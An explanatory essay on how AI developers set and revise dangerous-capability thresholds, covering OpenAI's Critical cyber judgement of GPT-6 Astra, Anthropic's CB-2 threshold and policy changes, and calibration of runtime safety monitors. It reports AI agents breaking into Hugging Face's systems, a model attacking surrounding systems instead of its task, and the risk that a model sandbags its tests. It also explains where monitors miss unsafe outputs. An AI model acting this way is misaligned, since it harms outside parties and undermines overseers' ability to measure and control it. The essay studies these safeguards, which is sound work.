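Bloomfield and Rushby, two engineers with long experience of aircraft and nuclear software, think the companies' frameworks are wrong to start with the model by itself. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, not of a component. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. A frontier model is a component that other companies build into products its developer has never seen, so testing the model alone can't show which hazards it will create.

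They also object to how companies show that a model is safe. The frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on further training of the same model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. In a critical system, engineers who can't fully trust a component add a separate guard that checks it while it runs, like the independent trip on a fuel tank.

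Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their usual methods are hard to apply when nobody knows where a model will be used or fully understands how it works. Since they published their criticism in 2024, OpenAI has put monitors and network barriers around its most capable models. These measures are closer to a guard, but some of the monitors are learned models, so the monitors need strong evidence of their own.

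### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention." A model also meets this definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

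In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra met either condition, and it began to act before it had decided.

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion or decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Stricter isolation, monitoring of all Astra agents, and a pause in internal work that didn't meet the new controls |
| 18 August | It needed stronger evidence before scaling up | It announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
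| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Stronger safeguards before release, and limited access to its advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | It released Astra |

The table can't show the effect of the threshold alone, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in July in which other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

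The evidence that Astra was Critical is strong but not entirely consistent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

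OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. However, it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

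OpenAI's wording refers to "many" hardened systems, and its experts report on two, so a strict reader could say that Astra fell short of the first condition. But when the evidence is this close to the threshold, the expected-cost rule favours treating the model as Critical. A false alarm would cause some delay and annoy some customers, while a miss could put a powerful tool for attacking hospitals or banks into general use with weaker protection.

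The Critical level didn't prevent the release, but it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The published criteria don't quantify what is sufficient. On one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI later added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Release therefore also depends on a second threshold, for the safeguards, which outsiders have less information to judge than the capability threshold.

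### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A company that acts when it can't rule out that a model has passed a threshold starts earlier than one that waits until the model has almost certainly passed it. Starting earlier leaves a margin for errors in the tests and time to install safeguards. For Astra, the time margin was 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September.

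In 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to need them. Perrigo (2025) describes this as the first real test of a 2023 pledge not to release certain models without adequate protection.

The phrase doesn't specify a probability, though. One reviewer might take it to mean a 1% chance that the model is past the threshold, and another a 30% chance. Read literally, it would apply to almost every model, because a finite test can't exclude a rare success. A short test can exclude little. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, for example, but even a model that solves a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

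Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better tools, more time or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed. It also says that it would probably not reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on them.

Refusals also lead tests to underestimate a model's capabilities, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers. On a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. Counting the 16 questions it declined to answer fully as correct raised its score to 90%, above the 80% threshold that OpenAI took from experts' answers. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, since its scores on three of four such tests were above their thresholds.

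Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Each company sets the size of its own margin and has to justify that choice.

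One of OpenAI's biology tests, which measures how well a model predicts the effect of changes to a protein, illustrates the calculation. OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern is 0.60. Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40. Suppose a company expects another gain of 0.10 before its next assessment and thinks the test understates ability by 0.05. Both errors make the model look safer than it will be, so the company should add them in full, as reactor engineers do with a bias, and subtract the total from the threshold. It would then act at 0.45, just above Astra's score.

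The 0.60 threshold is much less well supported than a reactor's safety limit. OpenAI based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting it was difficult. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scores 0.60 is than one that scores 0.50.

### Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. The company had already treated Claude Opus 5, described in its *System Card* (2026), as past CB-1 but not CB-2. In September 2026, it gave the more capable Opus 5.5 the same classification. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 also doesn't reach its autonomy threshold, which describes AI that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

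A model past CB-1 needs safeguards against helping people make known weapons. Opus 5 was already past CB-1, so only the judgement about CB-2 could have changed what Anthropic had to do.

Anthropic has based such judgements partly on trials of how much a model helps people, questioning by experts, and tests of laboratory knowledge. This evidence is becoming less informative. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluation of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model reached the top of many concrete tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. A test that every new model passes can show that a model is past CB-1, but not how close it is to CB-2.

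"Does not reach" is also a stronger claim than "cannot rule out". To support it, a company has to show that the model lacks an ability, and most tests are better at showing that a model has one. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the safeguard level Anthropic had chosen for the early 2026 model, but thought the company's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

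The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that a model could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them might meet the old wording and not the new one. If so, the threshold has moved closer to the harm it is meant to prevent.

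### When a company revises its own threshold

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. The policy also drops Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

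Anthropic's two main reasons were that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development.

The difficulties with Astra and Opus 5.5 support the first reason well, though a safety margin is also meant to cover uncertainty. The second is harder to assess. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, another one may add little risk, and a pause by one company may protect nobody. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, no threshold stops any of them. The danger to the public doesn't fall just because several companies are creating it. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its February 2026 Risk Report, which links its assessments to recommendations for the whole industry.

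Companies can't avoid some revision, because they write thresholds for models that don't exist yet and a test becomes useless once every model passes it. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High cyber level for this reason, and it announced in August that it would revise its framework. But it judged Astra on 1 September by the same wording it had published on 7 August.

A company might change a threshold because its next model is about to cross it. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues saw conflicts of interest as a challenge, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Until regulators set them, a company could apply the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results. If the results agree, the change was only a clarification for that model.

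### Setting the threshold for a runtime monitor

A dangerous model that passes its safeguard review still needs monitoring while it runs. At OpenAI, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches staff, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

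Using several stages helps limit the work of reviewing alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a day and its first detector flags 5% of the harmless ones. Spending 30 minutes on each flag would take staff about 250 hours a day.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study how to set a monitor's threshold so that one kind of error stays below a chosen limit. A second model reads the LLM's output as it appears and repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also interrupts more safe ones.

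To set the threshold, the company collects outputs that people or another model have labelled as safe or unsafe. Suppose it has n safe outputs, wants a false-alarm rate of at most ε, and finds that a given threshold would flag k of them. It picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. The added 1s account for the next output, which the company hasn't seen. This rule guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average over the sets of labelled outputs the company might have drawn, but an unlucky set could still give a threshold with a higher rate.

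A stricter version makes such bad luck rare by requiring an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate to be below the limit. With Schirmer and colleagues' bound at 95% confidence, the threshold could flag only 3 of the 199 outputs instead of 9. The company would get a firmer guarantee but catch fewer unsafe outputs, unless it labelled more data. The same method can limit misses instead, using outputs labelled unsafe.

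The researchers tested the method on wrong answers to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the guarantees. On the mathematics problems, the monitors flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than more complicated methods did, although some of those methods caught more errors in total.

A limit on false alarms does not limit how many unsafe outputs the monitor misses. The share it caught depended on the second model. It was close to 100% with a model trained for the particular task, but stayed below 80% with a general-purpose safety model on a different set of conversations. In another test, the researchers replaced the second model with the first model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the share of unsafe outputs caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

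The guarantee also requires the labelled outputs to come from the same mix as those the monitor will check in use. Suppose the monitor flags 30% of harmless conversations with security engineers and 4.5% of other harmless ones. If engineers make up 2% of harmless conversations, the overall false-alarm rate is about 5%. If the company then sells the model to security firms and the engineers' share rises to 40%, the rate rises to about 15% with the same monitor and threshold.

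A limit on misses is even more fragile, because people who want harmful help can change their behaviour once the monitor is in place, so that the old labelled examples no longer represent them. A model update can also make those examples unrepresentative by changing what the model writes. The company has to keep labelling new outputs and recalculating the threshold, as hospitals do with sepsis alerts, and between those checks the guarantee covers only the conditions the company last measured.
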